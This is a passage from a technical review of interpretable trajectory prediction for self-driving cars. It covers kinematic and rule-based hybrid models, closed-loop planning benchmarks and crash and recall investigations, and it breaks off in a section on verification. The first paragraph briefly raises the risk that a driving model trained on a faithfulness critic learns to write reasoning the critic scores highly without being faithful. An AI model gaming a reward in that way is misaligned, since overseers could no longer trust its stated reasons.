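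Developers can also train for faithfulness. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) rewards a driving model for an accurate trajectory, for reasoning that a separate critic model judges faithful, and for following a set format. It trains on American data, tests on about 20,000 scenarios from Germany, and measures faithfulness using Google's Gemini model. With any such reward, the model may learn to write text that the critic scores highly even if it is unfaithful. If the critic only checks whether the words match the trajectory, a model that chooses its path first and generates a matching reason afterwards could still receive the highest score.

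Removing objects from the input is a test that is harder to fool, and it is easier to do with a trajectory predictor than with a camera-based model. To delete a cyclist from a video, an engineer has to reconstruct the road behind, whereas a trajectory predictor's input is a list of road users. If the model predicts that a car will wait for a cyclist, the engineer can delete the cyclist from the list and check whether the model still predicts that the car will wait.

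## Models that combine learning with physics and rules

Designers can also build readable parts into a network before training it. A hybrid model might learn when a driver will brake but use equations of motion to determine the shape of the path. MixNet, the racing predictor whose paths can't leave the track, is one such model. Hybrids would remove the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability if they were as accurate as ordinary networks and as easy to check as equations. Whether they can do so depends on how much the readable part reduces accuracy and how much of the forecast it accounts for.

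### Equations as the last layer

Most networks output positions directly, so two successive positions can imply an acceleration that no car could achieve. A kinematic layer prevents this. For each time step, the network outputs an acceleration aₜ and a curvature κₜ (the change of heading per metre travelled), and fixed equations turn them into a path:

vₜ₊₁ = vₜ + aₜΔt

ψₜ₊₁ = ψₜ + vₜκₜΔt

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + vₜ cos ψₜ Δt

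yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + vₜ sin ψₜ Δt

These are the equations of the physics-based models, except that acceleration and curvature can change at every step. The designer enforces a limit by squashing the network's raw output z, for example with a = 8 · tanh(z). Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the acceleration stays between −8 and 8 m/s² whatever the network has learned. A raw output of 0.5 gives 3.7 m/s², and one of 100 gives 8 m/s².

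The deep kinematic model of Cui and colleagues, from 2020, was an early predictor of this type, but it did not explicitly use the lanes a car might follow. Girase, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Physically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, added them in a model called PTNet. PTNet takes possible paths from the centre lines of lanes, plus one path that ignores the map, and a network predicts several acceleration profiles for each. A steering rule called pure pursuit then picks a point on the path L = 10 m away and drives towards it along an arc with curvature

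κ = 2x/L²

where x is how far the point lies to the side. If the point is 1 m to the left, the curvature is 0.02 per metre, which is an arc with a radius of 50 m.

An engineer can plot the acceleration profile and see, for instance, that PTNet predicts a car will start braking in two seconds. The profile doesn't show why PTNet predicts this, because the profile comes from an ordinary neural network.

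The limits had almost no effect on PTNet's accuracy. Girase and colleagues compared it with GoalNet, which uses the same paths and the same type of network but has no kinematic layer. The average displacement error of the most likely trajectory was 2.04 m for PTNet and 2.05 m for GoalNet on nuScenes, and 2.38 m and 2.37 m respectively on the researchers' own, much larger dataset. They also report that PTNet needed only half as much training data, presumably because it didn't have to learn how cars move. The comparison is a good test of the kinematic layer because the two models differ mainly in their last stage. But GoalNet already followed lanes, so the result may not hold for less constrained networks.

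*Flash* (2022) combines all three classes of model. Inverse planning estimates each driver's goal, neural networks predict how the speed will change, and pure pursuit produces the trajectory.

### Impossible motion in the recordings

*TPK* (Baden, Abouelazm and colleagues, 2025) added kinematic layers to HPTR, a transformer that predicts the motion of vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. The layers limit vehicles and cyclists to 8 m/s² of acceleration or braking and a curvature of 0.3 per metre, which is a minimum turning radius of about 3.3 m. Pedestrians can turn on the spot, so the layers limit only their acceleration (8 m/s²) and speed (10 m/s).

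The researchers then checked how often trajectories broke these limits on Argoverse 2:

| | Recordings | HPTR | TPK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps that break a limit | 9.3% | 17.0% | 0% |
| Trajectories that break the acceleration limit | 11.0% | 56.0% | 0% |
| Trajectories that break the curvature limit | 23.6% | 42.0% | 0% |
| Trajectories that break any limit | 27.0% | 88.0% | 0% |

The recordings show vehicles accelerating at up to 202 m/s², about 25 times the limit. This is physically impossible, so the cause must be measurement noise. Positions in the dataset are 0.1 seconds apart, and an error of e metres in one position changes the calculated acceleration by 2e/0.1². An error of 5 cm makes a steadily moving car seem to accelerate at 10 m/s², and an error of 1 m gives 200 m/s². Curvature is even more sensitive to noise at low speed. If a car creeps forward by 1 cm while its estimated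 heading changes by 0.01 radians, its calculated curvature is 1 per metre, more than three times the limit.

HPTR's 88% is less alarming than it sounds, because a single bad step out of 60 makes a whole trajectory impossible, and a jitter of 5 cm would hardly affect a planner. The problem also barely affects pedestrians. In *Prior Knowledge Integration for Feasible and Interpretable Trajectory Prediction*, the bachelor's thesis behind TPK, Baden (2024) found impossible steps in 89% of HPTR's forecasts for vehicles and cyclists, but in only 0.3% of those for pedestrians.

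TPK's 0% also doesn't guarantee that its predictions are physically possible, because the stated limits don't cover sideways acceleration, which is v²κ. At 15 m/s, a turn at the maximum curvature of 0.3 per metre would require 67.5 m/s², more than eight times the roughly 8 m/s² that tyres can provide. TPK may never predict such a turn, but these limits don't rule it out. An engineer can find this gap by reading the limits, and could close it by also capping the curvature at 8/v².

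### What the limits cost

The table compares the networks' accuracy on Argoverse 2. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Network | Epochs | minADE | minFDE | Final error, one forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official HPTR | 75 | 0.69 m | 1.28 m | 6.17 m |
| Retrained HPTR | 15 | 0.82 m | 1.49 m | 6.57 m |
| TPK | 30 | 0.90 m | 1.51 m | 6.67 m |
| TPK | 15 | 0.97 m | 1.67 m | – |

The official HPTR was trained for longer and with a different loss, which also rewards good estimates of uncertainty. To use that loss in TPK, Baden and colleagues would have had to pass probability distributions through the kinematic equations. They also couldn't train for 75 epochs, which would have taken 30 days. They therefore retrained HPTR with TPK's simpler loss, but trained TPK for twice as many epochs. When both are trained for 15 epochs, TPK's minADE is 0.15 m (18%) higher than HPTR's.

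Cyclists account for more than three quarters of this increase. They are only 2% of the road users to forecast, but the published averages match an equal weighting of vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. After 15 epochs, TPK's minADE for cyclists was 1.42 m, compared with HPTR's 1.07 m. The differences were smaller for vehicles (1.03 m compared with 0.96 m) and pedestrians (0.47 m compared with 0.44 m). Baden applied the vehicle limits to cyclists unchanged and suspects that they are too strict, so looser limits might remove much of the increase.

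The kinematic layer by itself reduced accuracy, raising the average minADE from 0.82 m to 1.05 m. TPK recovered part of the lost accuracy by learning interactions separately for each class of road user and by using a rule about which neighbours matter.

Some of the accuracy lost by adding a kinematic layer is due to a flaw in the benchmark, which measures the distance to the recorded position even if that position is wrong. For example, tracking software might often place cars 1 m too far forward when they emerge from behind a van. The recorded car then jumps forward, and a network that has learned this pattern can predict the jump and score an error of zero. A network with a kinematic layer can't predict the jump, so it gets a worse score for a more realistic forecast. This only happens when the noise follows a pattern, because no network can predict random jitter.

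Baden and colleagues tried to measure this effect with an algorithm that was given the recorded future and followed it as closely as the limits allowed. On average, its path was 0.21 m from the recording and ended 0.57 m away. The researchers treat these figures as the lowest errors a network with these limits could achieve. However, the algorithm chooses the best move one step at a time, so it sometimes follows a stray measurement and then falls behind. A path that ignored the stray point could come closer. The algorithm's average error for cyclists was 0.86 m, which again suggests that their limits are too strict.

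So the noise explains some of TPK's lower accuracy, but these figures don't show how much. A more direct test would be to smooth the recordings and score both networks against the smoothed versions.

### A rule for which neighbours matter

Baden and colleagues also designed TPK to make its attention weights easier to interpret. In one scene, HPTR gave little weight to the vehicle directly ahead of the car it was predicting and a lot to one far behind. Their rule, DG-SFM, scores how important each neighbour should be. It adapts the social force model's idea of personal space, but makes the space egg-shaped so that it reaches further in the direction of movement.

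A neighbour scores highly if it is inside the predicted road user's space, or if the two are moving so that the road user enters the neighbour's space. To measure the latter, the rule moves both forward for one second at constant velocity and calculates

V(in one second) − V(now)

where V is the strength of the neighbour's space at the road user's position. It adds the two parts with fixed weights and converts the sums into percentages. If a car approaching quickly from behind has a sum of 1.5, a car ahead 0.5 and a parked car 0, their importance scores are 63%, 23% and 14%.

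TPK then mixes this score β with the network's own attention weight α:

combined weight = σα + (1 − σ)β

A small network sets σ, between 0 and 1, for each neighbour. If the network gives the approaching car a weight of 10%, the rule gives it 63%, and σ is 0.4, the combined weight is 0.4 · 10% + 0.6 · 63% = 42%, before the software rescales the weights to add up to 100%. Training includes a penalty for departing from the rule, because the network could otherwise set σ to 1, which would remove the rule's influence. When the researchers made this penalty as important as the forecasting error, the network learned to copy the rule rather than to forecast well.

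Adding the rule without a kinematic layer did not reduce accuracy as measured by minADE, which stayed at 0.82 m. But there is little evidence that the rule made the network more interpretable. Baden and colleagues measured how far the attention weights departed from the rule in each scene and correlated this with the forecasting error. The correlation was 0.13 for a network that had never used the rule, 0.23 for one guided by it, and 0.12 for the final version of TPK.

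These correlations are statistically significant because there are about 25,000 scenes, but they are weak. Even at 0.23, departure from the rule explains only about 5% of the variation in error. The final version's correlation is no higher than that of the network that never used the rule. The researchers also measured the departure with either the network's own weights or the combined weights, whichever gave the stronger correlation.

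They suggest that a monitor could alert a safety driver when attention departs strongly from the rule. If departures and errors were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.12, flagging the tenth of scenes with the largest departures would catch about 14% of the worst tenth of forecasts. Flagging the same number of scenes at random would catch 10%.

In one experiment in the thesis, Baden replaced the importance scores with random numbers in a network guided by an older rule. The network's minADE hardly changed, from 0.83 m to 0.82 m. Baden thinks the network may have mostly ignored the scores, or the information it gathered about neighbours may have had little effect on the forecast. Baden also suggests that many scenes don't require much information about neighbours. In any of these cases, a sensible-looking attention map is little help in explaining why TPK made a forecast. Agreement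 with the rule is also weak evidence, because the training penalty produces it.

### Keeping forecasts on the road

Limits on acceleration and curvature don't stop a network from predicting that a car will drive off the road. Networks often do this when researchers make small changes to the road layout in recorded scenes, a test known as a scene attack. Abouelazm, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving*, report that 66% of HPTR's forecasts left the road in this test.

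Their own network can only blend the edges of the road. The software first uses the map to find up to six directions in which the car could go, each with a left and a right boundary. For each point along the way, the network outputs a weight w between 0 and 1, and the path goes through

w · left boundary + (1 − w) · right boundary

On a road 7 m wide, a weight of 0.75 puts the path 1.75 m from the left edge. The network also predicts the acceleration, and pure pursuit follows the path.

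This reduced the share of forecasts that left the road from 66% to 1%. Most scores on the ordinary benchmark became slightly worse, although the final displacement error improved. Here the built-in structure makes the forecasts more robust as well as easier to check, which the ordinary benchmark doesn't measure. The remaining 1% suggests that the guarantee doesn't cover every case, perhaps because pure pursuit can cut a corner. The network also can't predict a turn into a driveway that is missing from the map.

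Another option is to add a layer that removes trajectories that break the vehicle's physical limits or leave the road, as *KI-PMF* (Vivekanandan, Abouelazm and colleagues, 2023) does. Abouelazm and colleagues object that such a model can only choose among trajectories from its training data, which may not fit an unfamiliar road.

### Real motions, traffic rules and lane-change parameters

Some hybrids use readable parts other than equations of motion or road edges. *Recall to Predict* (Vivekanandan, Abouelazm and Zöllner, 2026) starts each forecast from recorded motions. *Driving, Fast or Slow?* (Kohaut, Divo and colleagues, 2026) presents TraCS, which adjusts a network's probabilities according to traffic rules. *SAM-LLM* (Cao, Shi and Xu, 2025) uses a language model to predict four parameters of a lane change.

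| Model | What a person can inspect | What stays opaque | Accuracy compared with a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall to Predict | six recorded motions | why the network chose them and how it changes them | minFDE 1.33 m; HPTR 1.43 m |
| TraCS | the rules and each trajectory's compliance score | the trajectories and the decision to apply the rules | error score 0.2 to 0.3% lower than without rules |
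| SAM-LLM | four parameters and a formula | why the model chose these values | sideways error 5 to 9% lower, lengthwise error 4 to 8% higher than with coordinates |

A simpler approach is to combine the forecasts of separate models. Karle built a predictor for public roads from a constant-velocity model and two recurrent networks, with a selector that decides which forecast to use. He also discusses a weighted sum, which in its simplest form is

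forecast = w · physics + (1 − w) · network

If the physics model has a weight of 0.9, an engineer can see that the forecast relies mostly on physics. But a weighted sum, like a blend of prototype trajectories, can average two plausible futures into an implausible one. Selecting one forecast avoids this, but the engineer still needs to know why the selector chose it. Neither method limits the size of the network's errors.

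Recall to Predict has a bank of 4,096 recorded motions. For each forecast, the network retrieves six, such as a gentle left turn or a stop, and a decoder adapts them to the scene. Retrieving exact motions is easier to interpret than blending several, and Vivekanandan and colleagues found that it was also more accurate, with a minFDE of 1.24 m compared with 1.29 m.

The retrieved motions don't determine the final forecast, though, because the decoder can change them and is itself an ordinary network. Cutting the bank to 11% of its size raised the minFDE only from 1.27 m to 1.30 m, so the decoder can evidently make up for having far fewer motions to choose from. The probabilities worsened more, with mAP falling from 0.29 to 0.20. An engineer would need to compare each retrieved motion with the final trajectory to see how much of the forecast it explains.

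Vivekanandan and colleagues overstate their results when they say these prove that state-of-the-art forecasting doesn't require sacrificing interpretability. Their minFDE of 1.33 m is higher than DeMo's 1.17 m, and the table compares their model with HPTR, a different network, rather than with the same network without a bank. On the Waymo data, their best mAP was 0.34, compared with 0.42 for HPTR, a gap they attribute to poorly calibrated probabilities. They also acknowledge that the bank contains mostly vehicle motions and represents pedestrians and cyclists only coarsely.

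TraCS leaves the network's six trajectories unchanged and adjusts only their probabilities. A person describes the traffic rules in ordinary language, and a language model translates them into short logic programs. One says that pedestrians walk at no more than 5 km/h and enter the road only within 5 m of a crossing. The software calculates how likely each trajectory is to comply, then sets

new probability ∝ network's probability × compliance score

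Suppose only two trajectories are plausible. If the network gives them 60% and 40%, and their compliance scores are 0.2 and 0.8, the new probabilities are 27% and 73%.

People often break such rules, even by walking briskly, so applying them in every scene made all three tested networks less accurate. Kohaut and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network as a gate that selects when to apply them. The gate reduced an error score that combines displacement with the Brier penalty by an average of 0.004 to 0.006, from about 2.1. In the tenth of scenes where the original network did worst, it reduced the score by 0.04 to 0.09. A perfect gate would have reduced the average score by 0.04 to 0.12, so the rules contain useful information, but the gate usually fails to identify when they help.

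An engineer can read and correct every rule in TraCS, which isn't possible with rules that a network has learned implicitly. But if none of the six trajectories is right, TraCS can't add a better one. Evaluating the rules also takes about half a second, too long for a module that updates ten times per second.

In SAM-LLM, four readable parameters fully determine the path of a lane change: the sideways distance W, the duration D, the initial sideways speed v₀ and the change in forward speed. Cao and colleagues compared SAM-LLM with versions of LC-LLM that use the same language model but output coordinates. The table above uses the version that outputs four points.

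The formula suits sideways movement better than forward movement. Four seconds ahead, the forward error for lane changes to the right was 2.46 m, compared with 1.80 m for the four-point version. The model classified the manoeuvre correctly in 98.7% of cases, but it makes its prediction when the car reaches the lane marking, by which time a lane change is already obvious. The test covered only highways, and each prediction took 0.75 seconds.

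The formula for the sideways position also has a problem. As published, it is

y(t) = v₀t + (W − 2v₀D)/π · sin(πt/2D)

Its derivative at the start is W/(2D), whatever the value of v₀, and its derivative at time D is v₀. With W = 3.6 m, D = 4 s and v₀ = 0.8 m/s, the car starts moving sideways at 0.45 m/s and is still moving sideways at 0.8 m/s when the lane change should be over. The parameter called the initial sideways speed is therefore the sideways speed at the end. The path can still be accurate, because the researchers fitted the parameters to recorded lane changes, but an engineer who relied on the name would misread the forecast.

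## What prediction errors do to driving in simulation and in crashes

Making part of a predictor interpretable often makes it slightly less accurate. For example, TPK's minADE was 0.15 m higher than the ordinary network's after equal training. Such a loss matters only if it makes a car drive worse, which the usual benchmarks can't measure because no car acts on the forecasts. In a closed-loop test, a simulated car plans with the forecasts, moves, and then predicts again from its new position. In these tests, the link between displacement error and how well the car drives has been surprisingly weak.

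### Why a smaller error may not help

An error matters only if it changes the car's plan. Suppose a predictor puts an oncoming lorry 5 m too far back on a road with a central barrier, and a pedestrian 1 m too far from the edge of the lane. The lorry error is harmless, but the pedestrian error may keep the car from braking. Displacement error is still five times as large for the lorry. It also doesn't depend on the error's direction, although direction can affect safety. The self-driving car may follow too closely if the car ahead ends up 3 m closer than predicted, but it only loses a little time if that car ends up 3 m further away.

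Other drivers also react to the self-driving car. In a recording, they reacted to the car that collected the data, whose movements a predictor can't change. On the road, a predictor that makes the car hesitate at a merge lets another driver go first, which creates a scene that isn't in the recording. Hagedorn and colleagues add that software that predicts before it plans can't anticipate how others will respond to its plan.

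Computing time matters too, because a car at 15 m/s travels almost 4 m while it waits a quarter of a second for a forecast. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) point out in *Closing the Loop* that benchmarks require one forecast per scene, whereas a car makes new ones continually. If successive forecasts switch between "will turn" and "will go straight", the car may repeatedly brake and accelerate even though the average error is low.

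### Eight predictors in a simulated city

Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, directly tested how prediction errors affect driving. They ran a simulated car with each of eight predictors: constant velocity, constant acceleration, two nearest-neighbour methods and four neural networks. In 50 scenarios per predictor, the car followed a 50 m path among vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians on maps of real places. One of two planners controlled only the car's speed. RVO, the simpler planner, looks for a speed that avoids collisions in the near future. DESPOT allows for uncertainty and compares many possible futures.

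Tran and colleagues combined safety (how rarely the car came within 1 m of another road user), average speed and smoothness into a driving score between 0 and 1. They compared this score with each predictor's ADE on recordings from the same simulator. If lower errors always meant better driving, the correlation would be close to −1. Their figures imply a correlation of about 0 with RVO and +0.65 with DESPOT, so with DESPOT the less accurate predictors tended to drive better. They don't regard this as a real effect, and with only eight predictors it could be chance. Scoring each predictor on the best of six trajectories gave correlations of about −0.70 with RVO and +0.20 with DESPOT.

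They then measured ADE while each predictor was guiding the car, so the forecasts had to match how other road users responded to it. The correlations became about −0.77 with RVO and −0.51 with DESPOT. Accurate forecasts seem to help, but researchers have to measure accuracy in the situations that arise when the predictor guides the car. The result for DESPOT is still weak, and the other road users followed a simulator's motion model rather than behaving like real people.

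Computing time accounted for much of the rest. Slowing the simulation gave the software more time to plan. The table gives driving scores with the DESPOT planner for six of the predictors.

| Predictor | Time per forecast | Real time | Slowed 10 times | Slowed 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 ms | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 1 ms | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
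| Recurrent network, one road user's history | 10 ms | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT (network with map) | 24 ms | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| LaneGCN (network with map) | 24 ms | 0.637 | 0.711 | 0.742 |
| Nearest neighbour | 224 ms | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |

In real time, the planner drove best with the two kinematic models, by a wide margin. With thirty times as long to plan, it drove slightly better with the recurrent network than with constant velocity, but not with the networks that use a map. DESPOT needs many forecasts for each plan, which multiplies any delay. A planner that needs only one set of forecasts per update would lose less by using a network that takes 24 milliseconds. The experiment shows that a model's speed can matter more than its accuracy, but not that kinematic models are better for every planner.

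### A rule-based planner with constant-velocity forecasts

nuPlan is a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Each test starts from a recorded scene and lasts 15 seconds, with the software under test in control of one car. In non-reactive mode, the other road users repeat their recorded movements. In reactive mode, the other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model. The driving score, from 0 to 100, combines progress, comfort, speed and time to collision, and usually falls to zero if the car causes a crash.

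Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, built a planner called PDM-Closed that an engineer can follow from start to finish. It predicts that everyone else will keep a constant velocity. It then generates 15 candidate paths for the car by applying the Intelligent Driver Model at five target speeds along the centre of the lane and 1 m to either side. It simulates four seconds of each path, scores them for traffic rules, progress and comfort, and picks the best. If that path would still lead to a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop.

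The researchers tested several planners on Val14, a set of 1,118 nuPlan scenes. The last column shows how closely each planned path matched the human driver's path in the recording:

| Planner | Driving, reactive | Driving, non-reactive | Match with human path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver (learned) | 50 | 53 | 82 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 55 | 59 | 83 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 72 | 73 | 64 |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 54 | 50 | 86 |
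| Intelligent Driver Model | 77 | 76 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92 | 93 | 42 |

PDM-Open, a small network that receives only the lane centre and the car's own motion, matched the human path best but was among the planners that drove the car worst. In one scene, its small errors built up until the car left the road. The Intelligent Driver Model drove safely there, although it chose a different lane from the human driver, which lowered its match score. These scores concern the car's own path, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasting other road users.

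A hybrid version of PDM-Closed won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other entries. Its learned module changed only the part of the path more than two seconds ahead, which the simulated car's controller did not use, so only the rules and the constant-velocity forecasts affected how the car drove.

But the benchmark suited this planner. Dauner and colleagues designed the planner's scoring to resemble nuPlan's, and in reactive mode the other vehicles used the same car-following model as the planner. Recorded human drives scored only 80 in that mode, well below PDM-Closed, so the score is an imperfect measure of good driving. *nuPlan-R* (2025) found that rule-based planners and the hybrid scored lower when simulated traffic reacted more realistically.

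### What better forecasts add

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, changed the forecasts that PDM-Closed received on Val14. It scored 92.84 with constant-velocity forecasts, 93.80 with perfect knowledge of what the other road users would do, and 41.07 with no forecasts. It needed some forecast, but constant velocity provided nearly all of the benefit. One reason is that Val14 consists mostly of simple scenes, which a car can often handle by following its lane.

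Perfect forecasts did not improve three more complex systems that integrate prediction and planning either. In one scene, the DTPP system avoided a pedestrian when using its own inaccurate forecasts but hit the pedestrian when given perfect ones. This suggests that the planner used the perfect forecasts badly, so accurate forecasts might become more valuable as planners improve.

A planner also needs good paths to choose from. In a scene where the car had to change lanes several times to stay on its route, four learned methods each proposed 15 paths, none of which included a lane change. Distelzweig and colleagues extended PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, to propose paths in every lane along the route. The extended version outperformed earlier methods on interPlan, a benchmark with rarer and more interactive scenes than Val14.

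Bouzidi and colleagues deliberately selected scenes in which forecasts should matter. For two vehicles with crossing paths, they compared how long each would take to reach the crossing point:

|d₁/v₁ − d₂/v₂|

where d is the distance to that point and v the speed. A car 30 m away at 15 m/s arrives after 2 seconds, and one 20 m away at 8 m/s after 2.5 seconds. The small difference marks a possible conflict.

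Researchers combined two planners with kinematic models, three transformer networks, smaller versions of those networks and a perfect predictor. One planner uses only the most likely trajectory of each road user. The other prepares separate plans for different futures but keeps their first steps identical, so that the car can wait for more information before committing to one.

More accurate forecasts did not always lead to better driving. In some cases, smaller networks drove as well as the full versions or better. The largest reduction was in a network called MTR, which the researchers cut by 86%, from 65.2 million weights to 9.3 million. This weakens the practical case for very large predictors.

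Bouzidi and colleagues also found that forecasts should stay consistent from one moment to the next. An earlier study by Tran and colleagues found only a weak link between consistency and driving performance, perhaps because its planners controlled only speed. When a planner also controls steering, inconsistent forecasts can make the car steer back and forth.

### Learned planners since 2023

Learned planners have closed much of the gap with the rule-based planner PDM-Closed on nuPlan. According to *MDG* (2025), the learned Diffusion Planner scores 89.87 on Val14 in non-reactive mode, compared with 92.84 for PDM-Closed. The difference is larger in reactive mode, at 82.80 against 92.12. MDG's learned planner comes close to PDM-Closed without using rules to score its options.

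Some planners that combine learning with further processing have reached the top of the rankings. *CoPlanner* (2025) achieved the best Val14 results in its comparison in both modes, but only with a refinement step after the network. It ranks its options with a score like PDM-Closed's. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) excludes planners that rely heavily on rule-based correction, because it is unclear from their results how much the network contributed. *Mosaic* (2026) calls GIGAFLOW the leading learned planner. It combines rule-based and learned planners, which it treats as complementary.

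Rule-based planners have also improved. The one in *RAD-LAD* (2026) can replan its route while driving and clearly outperformed PDM-Closed and recent hybrids. Rule-based planners still do better than learned ones in some difficult situations. *LaWanle* (2026) cites a test with 28 kinds of events, in which a rule-based planner succeeded in 81% of cases and the best of 20 learned driving policies in 62%.

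None of these comparisons isolates the effect of forecasting other road users, because the planners differ in many other ways. Displacement error is probably most useful for comparing similar networks. Waymo's researchers found that lower forecasting loss went with fewer driving failures within one family of networks, but *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) notes that this relationship does not hold across different architectures. A difference of a few centimetres in displacement error is therefore a poor reason to prefer an opaque network to an interpretable model.

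### The pedestrian in Tempe

nuPlan gives the software correct positions and classes for all road users, which a real car doesn't have. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The car was travelling at about 70 km/h, with an operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's recorded data to reconstruct what the software had predicted:

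| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 s | unknown object | standing still |
| 4.2 s | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 s | vehicle | along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | alternately vehicle and unknown | alternately standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 s | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 s | bicycle | along the left lane |
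| 1.5 s | unknown object | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | bicycle | in the car's lane |

At least part of this predictor followed rules that a person can read. The software assigned each object a goal according to its class. For example, it expected a vehicle to continue along its lane. It predicted the object's path from this goal and the object's past positions. Unknown objects had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its past positions.

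The software reclassified the pedestrian so often that it kept losing the evidence that she was crossing the road. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although it could extrapolate their movement if it continuously classified them as pedestrians. A constant-velocity model with an unbroken track would probably have predicted that she would enter the car's lane.

Because the rules were readable, the investigators could trace the wrong forecasts to specific faults, and Uber could correct them. The revised software kept an object's past positions when the object was reclassified and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber reran the sensor data with newer software and reported that this version would have classified the pedestrian correctly at 88 m and started braking more than four seconds before the original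 impact. However, Uber ran the test itself, and because the new version included other changes, the result doesn't show how much the new prediction rules contributed.

Uber's engineers could have found these faults before the crash. The company's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators reported occasionally encountering people crossing between junctions. Because the rules were readable, an engineer could have worked out what they would predict for such a person, though readability doesn't ensure that anyone does this check.

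The wrong forecasts were only part of the problem. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road while distracted by her phone, and lists Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. When the software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for a second to avoid reacting to false alarms. It then planned only a gradual slowdown, because its strongest permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking. When the British organisation Thatcham Research recreated the crash with a dummy, a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

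### A hidden bus section and a towed pickup

In March 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of a bus at about 16 km/h. The bus had two sections connected by a flexible joint. The car detected both as the bus pulled out of a stop, but then the rear section hid the front one. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* explains that the software predicted the rear section's motion from the predicted path of the hidden front section. The car therefore responded too late when the visible rear section slowed down.

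The assumption made physical sense because the two sections of a bus have to move together, but the software mistakenly relied on an estimate for the hidden section when the car could measure the visible one. A simpler model that extrapolated the rear section's braking might have prevented the crash. Built-in knowledge of physics can make a forecast worse if the software applies it to the wrong information.

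Cruise identified the cause and updated its cars within two days. Its simulations indicated that the error was very rare, and its cars had driven more than a million driverless miles without another collision of this kind. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), which Cruise filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, covers 300 driving systems and traces the fault to a January 2023 software release. Cruise described the error in terms of bus sections and predicted paths, so its engineers evidently had some readable results. Neither account shows whether the faulty link between the sections was a hand-written rule or part of a network.

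Waymo disclosed less about two collisions in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup extended into the next lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup, the tow truck drove on, and a second Waymo car hit the same pickup a few minutes later. Nobody was hurt. Cars in a fleet share software, so one flaw can cause the same collision twice before anyone can correct it.

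In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo attributed the problem to an incorrect prediction of the towed vehicle's motion, but did not describe the predicted path or explain why the software chose it. One possible explanation is that the software expected vehicles to move in the direction they face, whereas the pickup was travelling backwards. Waymo began installing a fix nine days after the collisions and had updated all 444 affected vehicles by 12 January. Without a published explanation of the fault, outsiders can't tell whether Waymo found the precise cause or changed the software until the error disappeared in tests.

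### Recalls in 2025 and 2026

An empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a car in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. The car had been creeping out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane. According to Claims Journal (2025), the robotaxi predicted that the car would continue, so it slowed down and steered right, but the car stopped to give way. The driver's reaction to the robotaxi made the prediction wrong, and such reactions are difficult to reproduce with a fixed recording.

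Zoox described the fault as an "inaccurately confident prediction" in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025). The software had apparently given too much weight to the possibility that the car would pull out. minFDE ignores probabilities, so it would not penalise this error if another predicted trajectory showed the car stopping. A planner that prepared for both possibilities might have slowed down without steering into the space where the car could stop.

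Within two days, Zoox used simulation and analysis to establish that the fault occurred only above 40 mph (64 km/h). It confirmed the cause a day later and had updated all 270 affected vehicles by 17 April. It is unclear from the filing how the predictor worked or whether anyone could tell why it made a given prediction. Simulation, like deleting road users from a recorded scene, can show what triggers an error even if no one can tell how the model produced it.

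The documents for three 2026 recalls don't list prediction as the cause. One Waymo recall covered cars that could drive into standing water (NHTSA letters to Waymo, 2026), and another covered cars that could enter closed motorway construction zones (NHTSA, 2026). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), Avride reported that its cars could move into an adjacent lane without giving way or leaving enough room. NHTSA had opened an investigation after 21 incidents.

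Avride blamed "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence" and added explicit limits, including one that prevents a lane change when the software detects a potential conflict. Either a wrong forecast or a planner that ignores a correct forecast could lead to such a manoeuvre. Companies write these descriptions themselves and don't have to distinguish between the two causes, so recall records probably omit some prediction errors.

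## Verifying a prediction module

Cruise and Zoox traced wrong forecasts within days of a collision, but an approval authority has to judge the software before the car is on the road. The last premise of the argument for a trade-off is that safety approval requires inspection. Whether that is true depends on what an authority can reasonably require of a forecast, and whether a company can show that a network nobody can interpret meets those requirements.

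### Requirements for an uncertain forecast

No authority can require every forecast to come true, because a driver who hasn't decided whether to turn may do either. It can set weaker requirements:

- The predicted motion is physically possible.
- The probabilities are calibrated, so that about 30% of the turns forecast with a probability of 30% really happen.
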